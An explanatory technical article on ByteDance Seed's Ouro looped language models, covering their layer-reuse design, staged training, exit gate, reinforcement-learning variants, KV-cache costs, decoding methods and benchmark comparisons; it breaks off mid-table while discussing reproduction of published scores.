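# Ouro: ByteDance Seed's open looped language models

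## What Ouro is and how it was built

Ouro is a family of small, open-weight language models that run the same layers several times for each token (a word or piece of a word). ByteDance Seed, the AI research arm of the Chinese company ByteDance, released it at the end of October 2025 with ten partner institutions, including UC Santa Cruz, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the Quebec institute Mila. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and training. The name comes from the Ouroboros, the snake that swallows its own tail.

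ByteDance's *Ouro* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contains four checkpoints, or saved sets of weights: Ouro-1.4B, Ouro-2.6B, and a "Thinking" version of each. The numbers give the size in billions of parameters. The Thinking versions had further training on worked solutions. All four carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, though the model card, reproduced in slevinw's *Ouro-2.6B-Thinking* on Hugging Face, includes a warning that the model is for research only. The release drew attention for the claim that these two sizes match ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on a wide range of benchmarks.

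### Layers, hidden states and loops

A language model does arithmetic on lists of numbers called vectors. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. When a user types a sentence, the model looks up each token in a table to get its hidden state, a vector with 2,048 entries in both sizes of Ouro. Ouro is a transformer, like most current language models, and passes the hidden states through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an output head converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

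Write emb for the lookup table, M for the whole stack of layers and lmhead for the output head. An ordinary model computes lmhead ∘ M ∘ emb, where the rightmost operation comes first. A looped language model applies M several times before it reaches the output head:

F⁽ᵗ⁾ = lmhead ∘ M ∘ M ∘ … ∘ M ∘ emb  (with M applied t times)

Every M in this formula has the same parameters. With t = 1 the formula gives back the ordinary model. With t = 4, the setting in the released models, the hidden state that leaves the last layer goes back into the first layer three times. One pass through the stack is a loop, and the number of layers multiplied by the number of loops is the effective depth. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers, so its effective depth is 24 × 4 = 96. Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and an effective depth of 48 × 4 = 192. (The model card lists 24 layers for the larger model too, which is a mistake.)

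Looping does not increase the storage a model needs. The weights file in ByteDance's *Ouro-1.4B-Thinking* repository takes up 2.87 gigabytes, about two bytes per parameter, and would be the same size whether the model looped once or a hundred times. An ordinary model with 96 separate layers of the same width would need nearly four times as many parameters. Looping reduces only the parameter count, since the processor still has to do 96 layers' worth of arithmetic.

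The output head can be applied to the hidden state after any loop, so the model can in principle stop early. A small learned layer called the exit gate gives the probability of stopping after each loop. Zhu and colleagues otherwise chose standard components, but added a "sandwich" arrangement of normalization steps, which rescale the hidden state to keep its values from growing or shrinking out of control over repeated passes.

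### Where the idea came from

Reusing layers is older than the current generation of language models. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), a study of small recursive models, traces it to Graves's 2016 work on adaptive computation time, a method by which a recurrent network learns how much computation to spend on each input. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) brought that method into the transformer and applied one block of shared weights repeatedly. They wanted to fix a weakness of ordinary transformers, which failed at tasks as simple as copying a string when the string was longer than any in the training data. The Universal Transformer did better than standard transformers on a range of algorithmic and language tasks, and scored 0.9 BLEU points higher on English-to-German translation. Many later teams kept the shared weights but no longer had the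 model learn when to stop.

Interest revived when researchers began to connect loops with reasoning. A model that writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps in text before the answer, is already a kind of loop because it runs once per token and feeds each new token back in. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) pointed out this likeness in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* and proved that a looped transformer can in theory simulate a chain of thought inside its hidden states. The looped transformer updates many positions at once, while a chain of thought adds one token at a time. The proof establishes that suitable weights exist, but not whether ordinary training would find them.

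Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at a larger size in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. It loops only a block of four layers between fixed input and output layers, repeating the block 32 times on average during training. Ouro loops its entire stack of layers four times.

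Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", has the same goal but a different method. In Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues' *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), the model runs once through its layers, then uses its last hidden state in place of the next token's input vector. The recurrence therefore runs from one position to the next, while in Ouro it runs in depth, at a single position. Coconut also needs training data with solutions written out in words, and each training stage replaces one written step with hidden-state "thoughts".

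Earlier models also used looping, and Zhu and colleagues mainly added scale. They trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn had, with loops from the first token, and trained the exit gate together with the rest of the model. They argue for doing this in pre-training because chain-of-thought methods leave reasoning until afterwards, and so make too little use of the text that makes up nearly all of a model's training data.

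### Training, stage by stage

In pre-training, a model predicts the next token of existing text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are. The team pre-trained Ouro in stages, moving from bulk web text towards smaller amounts of higher-quality data. Every pre-training dataset is openly available.

| Stage | Amount | Loops | Longest sequence | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training I | 3T tokens | 8 | 4K tokens | Web text, with some code and mathematics |
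| Pre-training II | 3T tokens | 4 | 4K | The same mixture |
| Annealing | 1.4T tokens | 4 | 16K | Selected web text, mathematics, code |
| Long context | 20B tokens | 4 | 64K | Long documents |
| Mid-training | 300B tokens | 4 | 32K | Questions with answers or worked solutions, plus earlier data |
| Fine-tuning (Thinking versions only) | 8.3M examples | 4 | 32K | Worked solutions in mathematics, code and science; chat |

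Training began with a single model of 24 layers and eight loops, but the loss soon spiked and the gradients oscillated. A gradient is the error signal that training sends backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change. With eight loops, that signal passes through the same 24 layers eight times, for a total of 192 layer applications. Zhu and colleagues hypothesize that this allowed small disturbances to compound. They cut the loops to four for the second phase and kept that number to the end.

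They also made other changes for stability. They increased the batch size, the amount of text used for each update, from 4 million to 8 million tokens, and halved the weight of the loss term that pushes the exit gate to spread its choices evenly over the loops. They kept learning rates low because they had found that looped models need lower rates than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, though they were unable to do a full search for the best value. Because they made so many changes in one run, it is hard to say how much of the improvement in stability came from the change in loop count.

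At this same point the family split in two. The 1.4B model kept its 24 layers. For the 2.6B model, the team duplicated the 24 trained layers to get 48, which is known as upcycling and avoids starting again from random weights. They describe the step as unusually smooth and credit the shared weights. This makes sense because, if the copies sit behind the originals, four loops through 48 layers start out as almost the same computation as the eight loops through 24 that the model had been running. Both also have an effective depth of 192 layers. So if the larger model became stable after the change, depth alone probably did not cause the spikes, and the number of times each parameter recurs is a more likely cause.

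The 7.7 trillion training tokens reported for each model include a shared first 3 trillion, and the 2.6B model had its 48 layers only for the remaining 4.7 trillion.

Most of the web text in the two large phases came from Nemotron-CC, an English collection that made up 73% of the mixture. Another 15%, about 900 billion tokens, was Chinese. The team took Ouro's vocabulary from SmolLM2, a small model for code and Latin-alphabet languages. That vocabulary has no Chinese entries, so it splits each Chinese character into several byte fragments. The team therefore dropped Chinese from the annealing stage onwards.

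Annealing means lowering the learning rate while raising the quality of the data. Two thirds of the 1.4 trillion tokens in this stage came from the higher-quality part of Nemotron-CC, a fifth was mathematics, and roughly a tenth was instruction-style material, such as requests with model answers. The project page, ByteDance Seed's *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), lists this stage as "chain-of-thought annealing" and the next as long-context chain-of-thought training. That seems to be a misreading of CT, which stands for continual training in the paper. If the label were right, Ouro would have been trained on more than a trillion tokens of written reasoning. The long-context stage used 20 billion tokens of ordinary long documents.

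Mid-training is the first stage to include a substantial amount of written reasoning. The team merged more than twenty open fine-tuning datasets, removed overlaps with common benchmarks, and drew 90 billion tokens from the result. Some examples give only a question and its answer, while others include a chain of thought between the two. The stage's other 210 billion tokens repeat material from earlier stages to keep the model from drifting. The base models are therefore trained on a good deal of worked reasoning before any fine-tuning.

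### Reasoning in both ways

The Thinking versions are the base models fine-tuned for two passes over 8.3 million examples. The examples consist of 3.5 million in mathematics, 3.2 million in code, 808,000 in science and 767,000 of conversation.

These examples teach it to write out its reasoning. The model card lists an "Explicit Thinking Process" among the features, and ByteDance tags the repository "chain-of-thought". *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) prints in full a typical answer to a logic puzzle from a later version of the 2.6B model. The model copies out the facts and the rules, draws the deductions in sentences and then gives a letter. Each token of that text has gone through four loops. The Thinking versions therefore reason in both hidden states and words, so it is wrong to describe them as reasoning in hidden states instead of words. Their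 scores on hard mathematics measure the two together.

### Reinforcement learning

Most reasoning models go through one more stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks the final results, and training makes the tokens of the answers that pass more likely. Zhu and colleagues tried this on the fine-tuned models with two common algorithms, GRPO and DAPO, and about 17,000 problems, but found no significant gain.

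They attribute the failure mainly to variable depth. Reinforcement learning needs huge numbers of sampled answers, and vLLM and SGLang, the fast software for generating them, are designed for models in which every token takes the same path. A model with early exit may stop after two loops on one token and four on the next. They first tried generating every token with four loops, then computing the update as if the model had stopped where the exit gate would have stopped it. But the tokens then came from the fourth loop while the loss came from an earlier one, so the update corrected a computation that had not produced the text, and performance did not improve.

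They then fixed the depth at four loops for both sampling and updates, which removes the mismatch. Training ran normally but still did not beat the fine-tuned checkpoint, which weakens the software explanation. The authors suggest that models this small may have little left to gain after so much fine-tuning. The model also kept using fewer loops when that helped, even though this training had always used four, and the authors could not say why.

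Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, blame the training objective. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group and adjusts token probabilities accordingly, but it uses only the probabilities after the last loop, so earlier loops get credit only indirectly. Their method, RLTT (for "reward latent thought trajectories"), computes the probability of each generated token after every loop and applies the reward to all four. Results were similar whether they weighted the loops equally, favoured later ones or followed the exit gate. Kirin's "Ouro-RLTT" checkpoint, discussed later in connection with hidden-state reasoning, is Ouro-2.6B-Thinking trained with this method.

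The training run was small, with 140 steps on four GPUs. Each step used 32 competition mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and at most 2,048 tokens per answer. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, RLTT beat GRPO by 5.8 points on the 1.4B model and by 10.9 on the 2.6B model. It also helped on tests outside mathematics, most of all on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the 2.6B model gained 18.7 points.

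Much of this gain comes from shorter answers. The evaluations cut the model off after 3,072 tokens or fewer, and a model that has not finished by then scores nothing. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 2.6B model scored as follows at different limits:

| Token limit | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | After GRPO | After RLTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 78.4 |
| 2,048 | 67.8 | 71.6 | 86.0 |
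| 3,072 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| 4,096 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 89.8 |

RLTT's lead over GRPO shrinks from 36 points to 9 as the token limit rises. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the lead disappears. RLTT scores 94.0 against GRPO's 59.7 in the main comparison, but the GRPO model reaches 94.5 when it is allowed up to 3,072 tokens, which is level with RLTT's score at 512 tokens.

Williams and Tureci give an argument for why their method, RLTT, shortens answers. Let S(L) be the best expected reward with at most L tokens, and suppose that each token carries a penalty c for the model's uncertainty about it. Training then favours the length that maximizes S(L) − φcL, where φ sets the weight of the penalty. RLTT averages uncertainty over all the loops, and early loops are less certain than the last, so c rises and the best length falls or stays the same. They assume that uncertainty acts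 as a penalty during training. The argument fits the results, but it gives no reason to expect better answers when length is unlimited.

It is not yet known whether RLTT enables Ouro to solve problems it couldn't solve before. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math competition, the 2.6B model trained with RLTT scored 33.3% with a limit of 3,072 tokens, twice its score with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues had reported 64.7% for the same model before any reinforcement learning, under their own test settings. The short token limit is the most likely reason for most of that gap, and a comparison at full length would be more informative. RLTT also gives up Ouro's ability to vary the number of loops, since it trains and tests the model at a fixed four and doesn't use the exit gate.

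## How the models choose their depth, and what looping costs

The exit gate, which RLTT leaves unused, is meant to save computation on easy tokens. It is a single linear layer that reduces the hidden state to one number after each loop t. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts that number into λₜ, the probability of stopping after loop t, given that the model has not stopped before.

To stop at loop 3, a token must first get past loops 1 and 2. The overall probability of stopping at each loop is therefore:

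p(1) = λ₁

p(2) = (1 − λ₁)λ₂

p(3) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)λ₃

p(4) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)(1 − λ₃)

The last line has no λ₄ because loop 4 takes whatever probability is left, which makes the four values add up to 1. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 after the first three loops:

| Loop | λ | Probability of stopping here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.46 |
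| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 | 0.784 |
| 4 | not used | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216 | 1 |

Whoever runs the model sets a threshold q, and the model stops at the first loop where the running total of this distribution reaches q, rather than at a loop drawn at random. In the example, it stops at loop 2 when q = 0.4, loop 3 when q = 0.5 and loop 4 when q = 0.8. Users can therefore trade accuracy for speed without retraining.

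### Stage I: training the gate with the model

Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages. In Stage I, which runs through all of pre-training, each loop makes its own prediction of the next token and has its own loss ℓ(t). The training loss for one token is

L = p(1)ℓ(1) + p(2)ℓ(2) + p(3)ℓ(3) + p(4)ℓ(4) − βH(p)

The first four terms are the expected prediction loss. H(p) = −Σ p(t) log p(t) is the entropy, which measures how evenly the gate spreads its probability. It is zero when one loop has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log 4 ≈ 1.39, when each loop has a quarter. The example distribution has an entropy of 1.29.

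Without the entropy term, the gate would end up always choosing the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so moving probability to loop 4 lowers the expected loss. Loop 4 then carries more weight in training and improves faster than the others, which shifts even more probability to it.

The size of β determines how much a later loop has to help before it gets most of the probability. If the four losses were fixed, L would be lowest with p(t) proportional to e^(−ℓ(t)/β). At β = 0.05, the value for most of Ouro's training, a loop whose loss is 0.05 lower gets 2.7 times the probability, and one whose loss is 0.2 lower gets 55 times. Early exits therefore get substantial probability only where further loops lower the loss very little. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the average probabilities were 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 for loops 1 to 4, or 3.3 loops on average, according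 to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026). *CHASE* (2026), which trained exit gates for a different looped model, found that too small a β could collapse the distribution and too large a β constrained the gate too much.

Subtracting entropy is the same, up to a constant, as penalizing the gate for departing from a uniform prior, which treats all four loops as equally likely. PonderNet, an earlier method, used a geometric prior, which makes each loop less likely than the one before. Zhu and colleagues compared the two on a looped model with 776 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. The uniform prior gave a lower and steadier training loss, and the difference grew as the geometric prior favoured early exits more strongly. They attribute this to the geometric prior giving the deep loops too little training. Some of the difference in loss may be arithmetic, since a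 gate that favours early loops also puts more weight on their worse predictions. But they report that the uniform prior also gave better accuracy for the same average number of loops.

### Stage II: teaching the gate when to stop

In Stage II the team froze the language model and trained only the gate, based on how much each loop actually helped. Let I be the drop in a token's prediction loss from loop t − 1 to loop t, or zero if the loss rose. The training label is

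w = σ(50(I − 0.005))

and training pulls the gate's probability of continuing, 1 − λₜ, towards w. Zhu and colleagues describe a label near 1 as a signal to continue and a label near 0 as a signal to stop. However, I cannot be negative, so the label never falls below σ(−0.25), or about 0.44:

| Improvement I | Label for continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 |

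The gate thus gets strong signals to continue but only weak ones to stop. When a loop brings no benefit, a gate that matched its labels perfectly would give only a 56% probability of stopping. The model can still exit early, because two such loops in a row raise the cumulative probability of stopping to at least 0.81, and users can lower q.

The formula still favours continuing in two ways. A loop that makes the prediction much worse gets the same label as one that changes nothing, so the gate never learns that a loop can do harm. Random fluctuations in the loss also raise the average label. If a loop lowers the loss by 0.1 on half of a group of similar tokens and raises it by 0.1 on the other half, the average gain is zero, but the average label is about 0.71.

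### How well the gate chooses

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the Stage II gate reached about 66% at an average of 2.5 loops, while the gate from pre-training alone reached about 64%. Running all four loops gave just over 67%. Zhu and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no training and stops looping once the hidden state changes by less than a set amount between loops. At moderate depths, its accuracy was within one or two points of the Stage II gate's.

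At fixed depth, Ouro-1.4B scores 60.4% with two loops and 66.7% with three, so running half the questions at each depth would average 2.5 loops and score about 63.6%. The pre-training gate scores only slightly higher, and Stage II adds about two points. A later study, discussed with hidden-state reasoning, found that the gate had no robust advantage over a random mix of depths.

Simple stopping rules also did about as well as the gate in tests by Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*. They ran both base models on six benchmarks and compared the gate with rules based on the model's confidence or on how much its hidden states were still changing. In the twelve comparisons, the best simple rule had higher accuracy in five and used fewer loops in seven, including three where it did both. Most differences in accuracy were under one point and came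 from single runs, so the two approaches are roughly even. The best rule varied by benchmark, which is a practical point in favour of the gate.

Popescu and colleagues suspect that training a gate jointly with the model damages the hidden states it chooses from. They tested this on arithmetic modulo 23 with four-layer models using up to six loops, some with a learned gate and others trained with fixed weights on the loops. With fixed weights favouring early loops, a simple confidence rule reached 99% accuracy at about 1.6 loops on average. Models with a learned linear gate and the matching prior needed 2.8 loops for 95% and never reached 98%. When the researchers froze both kinds of model and fitted new gates, the gates worked well on the fixed-weight models but did not improve the jointly trained ones, so the hidden states were the main limit. A gate trained on loss improvements, like the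 one in Ouro's Stage II, tended to exit later without doing better, as expected from the lopsided labels.

In these small models, weights that favoured early loops worked better than uniform ones, the opposite of Zhu and colleagues' result at 776 million parameters. Modular arithmetic is very different from web text, and the released Ouro models cannot be used to resolve the disagreement because their hidden states are already fixed.

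### Accuracy by number of loops

Zhu and colleagues also ran the finished models at every fixed depth from one loop to eight, twice the depth of their final training:

| Loops | 1.4B base, MMLU | 2.6B base, MMLU | 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 64.7 |
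| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 57.0 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 56.3 |
| 7 | 65.3 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 49.7 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.0 |

The second loop brings by far the largest gain, and the fourth adds about one point on MMLU. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* gives some idea of what changes from loop to loop by translating hidden states into the words they most strongly suggest. When asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, Ouro ranks "Paris" first after one loop. For a question about the country shaped like a boot, the first loop yields only words about footwear, and "Italy" appears in the second. The answer to 47 + 38 doesn't settle until the fourth loop.

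The peak at three loops on AIME 2024 may be chance, since the test has only 30 problems. On AIME 2025, the same model scores 50.7 with three loops and 50.3 with four. The fall to 39.0 at eight loops is too large to explain by chance. The base models lose only two or three points on MMLU over the same range. One likely reason for the difference is that a Thinking model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so small errors at each token can build up.

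### Why more loops do not help

A model that improves from loop 1 to loop 4 would do at least as well at loop 8 if its hidden states approached a good fixed point, meaning a state that another loop leaves unchanged. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that tokens in Huginn, an earlier looped model, approach fixed points, though at different depths and not always in reading order.

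Kolawole, Jim and colleagues (2026), in *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope*, compare such a model to a ball that rolls into a bowl and comes to rest. They found that Huginn and another looped model, Recurrent-OLMo-2, settle like this, while Ouro does not. The reason they give is that Ouro's accuracy falls with extra loops. This evidence is indirect, since accuracy could also fall if a model settled in a state that its output head decodes poorly.

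Whether a model's hidden state settles affects how reliably it can recover from compression. Storing Huginn's looped weights in 3 bits cut its score on the GSM8K word problems from 42% to 3%, but running the second half of the loops at full precision brought it back to 40%. Those later loops pull the hidden state back to where it should have settled. The same fix helped some compressed Ouro models, but it isn't guaranteed to work when the hidden state doesn't settle.

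Ouro's accuracy can decline slowly as loops are added past its peak. *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on true-or-false logic circuits, where guessing scores 50%, Ouro-2.6B peaks at 64.2% with four loops and still scores 58.3% with 32. When the researchers removed the normalization step that rescales Ouro's hidden state between loops, accuracy dropped to zero by the fourth loop because the model stopped giving either valid answer. The hidden states never much more than doubled in size, which counts against the usual explanation that they grew out of control.

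Viakhirev and colleagues also trained small models from scratch without this step. These did at least as well as models with it, and better beyond the trained depth. They conclude that the step is not essential, and that performance depends on running a model with the same kind of loop it had in training. This could also explain Ouro's decline. In the last 4.7 trillion tokens of pre-training, no layer processed the output of a fourth loop. Training on the first 3 trillion tokens used eight loops, but any ability the model gained from them seems to have faded. Huginn's training varied the number of loops at random, and the model receives the original input again at every loop. Either difference may help it keep working at greater depths.

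### What each loop costs

Four loops take four times the arithmetic of one, and they also need more memory during generation. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, which its attention steps read. Ouro's hidden states differ from loop to loop, so each loop needs its own cache.

Ouro-1.4B's key-value cache takes up 24 layers × 4 loops × 2 vectors × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes, or 768 KiB per token, the figure given in *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026). At 32,768 tokens, the cache takes up 24 GiB, about nine times the size of the weights file. Looping also slows generation, because the processor fetches the shared layers again on every loop and so reads about 10.1 GB of weights to generate one token. Once the texts in progress exceed about 12,800 tokens in total, it reads more data from the cache than from the weights.

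Zhu and colleagues tested whether the loops could share one cache. While the model processed the prompt, they could not: sharing cost more than 10 points on GSM8K. While it generated the answer, the result depended on which loop's cache they kept:

| Cache kept during generation | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Cache size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four loops | 78.92 | 82.40 | Full |
| Last loop only | 78.85 | 80.40 | One quarter |
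| Average of the four | 78.73 | 78.52 | One quarter |
| First loop only | 18.73 | 8.43 | One quarter |

Keeping only the last loop's cache barely lowers the score on GSM8K and lowers it by two points on the harder MATH-500. These scores are for the 1.4B base model, so they do not measure the effect on the Thinking versions, which write much longer answers.

Other researchers have changed the models themselves. In *Looped Latent Attention*, O'Neill and Reid (2026) compress the caches of different loops together, using the regular way keys and values change from loop to loop. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) trains looped models to approach fixed points so that the loops can share a cache. *Memory-Efficient Looped Transformer* proposes an architecture in which memory does not grow with the number of loops.

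### Early exit in practice

Early exit would reduce computation, but it leaves gaps in the cache. If a token stops after two loops, it has no keys and values for loops 3 and 4, which a later token needs if it runs all four. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) points out that Ouro's released code avoids this problem by always computing four loops and then selecting the output of an earlier one. This gives the scores of early exit without saving any time. Those scores are also somewhat optimistic for generated text, because later tokens can still use cache entries from loops that a real early exit would have skipped.

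The same paper proposes Ragged KV, which reuses the keys and values from a token's last completed loop for the deeper loops it skipped. Variable depth also makes it harder to run many requests at once, as it did in reinforcement learning. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) addresses this by scheduling tokens one loop at a time. This requires predicting one loop ahead whether a token will stop, and a gate trained to do so worked as well as one without the advance prediction.

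The gate can save time on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't write a long answer. Popescu and colleagues measured Ouro-1.4B on a consumer graphics card. On the science questions of ARC-Easy, the gate cut the average number of loops from 4 to 2.5 and the time per question from 171 to 108 milliseconds, while accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.4%. On CommonsenseQA, the gate made the model 1.24 times as fast and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

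*Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reverses early exit. A new token skips the first loops and enters the last ones, where it can use a full-depth cache. This needs light fine-tuning because the size of the hidden states differs between loops. With two loops per token, Ouro-2.6B scored 16.9 points higher with late entry than with trained early exit at the same speed. The cache-sharing results are consistent with this, since Ouro performs well without the early loops' caches but badly without the last loop's.

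Speculative decoding aims to save time without changing the output. It drafts several tokens with less computation, checks them at full depth and keeps those the model would have written anyway. In one short example with Ouro-1.4B, *LoopAhead* (2026) needed 13 loops, compared with 15 for an earlier method. *PackLoop* (2026) includes a proof that its version gives the same tokens as ordinary decoding, except where rounding can change the choice between nearly tied tokens.

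### LoopCD: using the first loop to correct the last

Another approach gets more accuracy out of the same four loops. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, a paper from Apple, introduce LoopCD, short for loop contrastive decoding. It needs no training. The output head gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and LoopCD compares the scores after the first loop, z₁, with those after the last, z₄:

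z′ = z₄ + ω(z₄ − z₁)

This pushes each score further in the direction the loops have already moved it. Suppose one token's score rises from 2.0 to 3.0 while another's rises from 3.0 to 3.1. Ordinary decoding ranks the second token higher. With ω = 0.3, the first token gets 3.3 and the second 3.13, so the first ranks higher. An adaptive version uses a larger ω when the two most likely tokens are close together.

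With adaptive LoopCD, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking rose from 61.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2024, from 49.6% to 56.9% on AIME 2025, and from 64.1% to 67.3% on OlympiadBench. OlympiadBench has many more problems, so its gain of three points is probably the more reliable estimate. On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was under one point for both base models, and WinoGrande scores fell. The 1.4B Thinking model rose from 50.8% to 59.2% on AIME 2024, still below the 65.0% that Zhu and colleagues reported for it without LoopCD. Differences in test settings can therefore affect scores more than LoopCD does.

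LoopCD helps mostly on questions where the models are unsure. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it added between 6 and 13 points on the fifth of questions where they were least sure, and almost nothing where they were most sure. When the models generated text, setting LoopCD's strength, ω, above about 0.3 caused steep losses, because each changed token affects all that follow.

LoopCD raises accuracy by extending the change between loops 1 and 4, while running a fifth loop usually lowers it. So the direction in which the loops move a prediction is still informative at the point where Ouro's layers stop being reliable. Liu and colleagues also found that LoopCD let other looped models run half as many loops with no loss of average accuracy, which cut the arithmetic by 22.5% to 48.2%. They did not test this on Ouro.

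## Do small looped models match larger ones?

Zhu and colleagues make the claim about 12-billion-parameter models in their abstract. In their introduction, they write more precisely that Ouro-1.4B matches models of about 4B parameters on most benchmarks and Ouro-2.6B matches models of about 8B. The 12B model is Google's Gemma 3 12B, which Ouro-2.6B outscores on nine of twelve tests. The closest rivals are from Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 family of open models.

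| Test | Ouro-1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro-2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH-500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| OlympiadBench (Thinking) | 71.6 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 75.3 |
| AIME 2025 (Thinking) | 46.3 | 51.3 | 50.3 | 66.7 |
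| GPQA (Thinking) | 45.5 | 54.5 | 52.7 | 59.1 |

On the twelve tests for base models, Ouro-1.4B beats Qwen3-4B on four and loses on the other eight by one to six points. Ouro-2.6B and Qwen3-8B win six each. "Comparable" fairly describes most of these results, and Ouro is far ahead only on MATH-500. The claim is weaker on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-8B leads Ouro-2.6B-Thinking by 16 points, or about five of the 30 problems. Both Ouro Thinking models are slightly ahead on BeyondAIME, a set of harder problems. The 1.4B model scores 34 against 31 for Qwen3-4B, and the 2.6B model scores 39 against 38 for Qwen3-8B.

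### Parameters and compute

The claim is about stored parameters. Comparing computation means counting a parameter each time the model uses it. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses a standard estimate of two operations per token for each use of a parameter, or six during training. With four loops, Ouro-2.6B applies about 4 × 2.6 = 10.4 billion parameters per token, somewhat more than Qwen3-8B. Ouro-1.4B applies about 5.6 billion, compared with 4 billion for Qwen3-4B.

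Ouro does more arithmetic per token than the Qwen3 models it matches, but its weights take up less memory. At two bytes per parameter, Ouro-2.6B's weights take up about 5 gigabytes, compared with about 16 for an 8B model. On long texts, Ouro's larger KV cache uses up some or all of that saving.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of training compute. The estimate leaves out the arithmetic of comparing tokens in attention and counts eight loops through 24 layers for the first 3 trillion tokens of both Ouro models.

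| Model | Training tokens | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 7.7T | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-4B | 36T | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Ouro-2.6B | 7.7T | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 36T | 17 × 10²³ |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12T | 8.6 × 10²³ |

By this estimate, Ouro-2.6B needed less than a third of Qwen3-8B's training compute. That is a good result, but looping may not explain it. Small models gain less and less from additional tokens, so training Qwen3 on 36 trillion may have been an inefficient way to reach the same scores. By contrast, Ouro-1.4B used almost four times as much compute as Gemma 3 4B, which was trained on only 4 trillion tokens.

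### What the benchmark tables leave open

Ouro differs from its rivals in much more than looping. Its mid-training data included many worked solutions, which are good preparation for tests like MATH-500. ByteDance did not release an ordinary model trained on the same data, so nobody can tell how much of Ouro's scores comes from the data and how much from looping.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests how large that effect can be. It includes a looped model trained on one twenty-fifth as many tokens as Ouro-1.4B. The model trails Ouro on every benchmark except GSM8K, and the model's mid-training data included that benchmark's training problems.

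The scoring raises a separate problem. Zhu and colleagues used public software for eleven of the twelve base-model tests, but in-house software for MATH-500, where Ouro has its largest lead. Some other models' MATH-500 scores look odd. Gemma 3 1B gets 41.0 on these competition problems but only 2.1 on GSM8K's grade-school problems. All scores for the Thinking versions also come from in-house software, with a language model judging the answers. In those results, Qwen3-8B scores 48.0 on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, while the smaller Qwen3-4B scores 51.9. All models had the same prompts, but one set of prompts can suit some models better than others.

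Outside users have checked some of Ouro's own scores. In the Hugging Face thread *Differences in the results of the reproduction test on lm-evaluation-harness*, one user reported 60.8 on GSM8K for Ouro-1.4B, 18 points below the published figure. A second user traced the difference to the chat template, the markup that wraps a prompt as a turn in a conversation:

| Test, Ouro-1.4B | Published | With chat template | Plain text |
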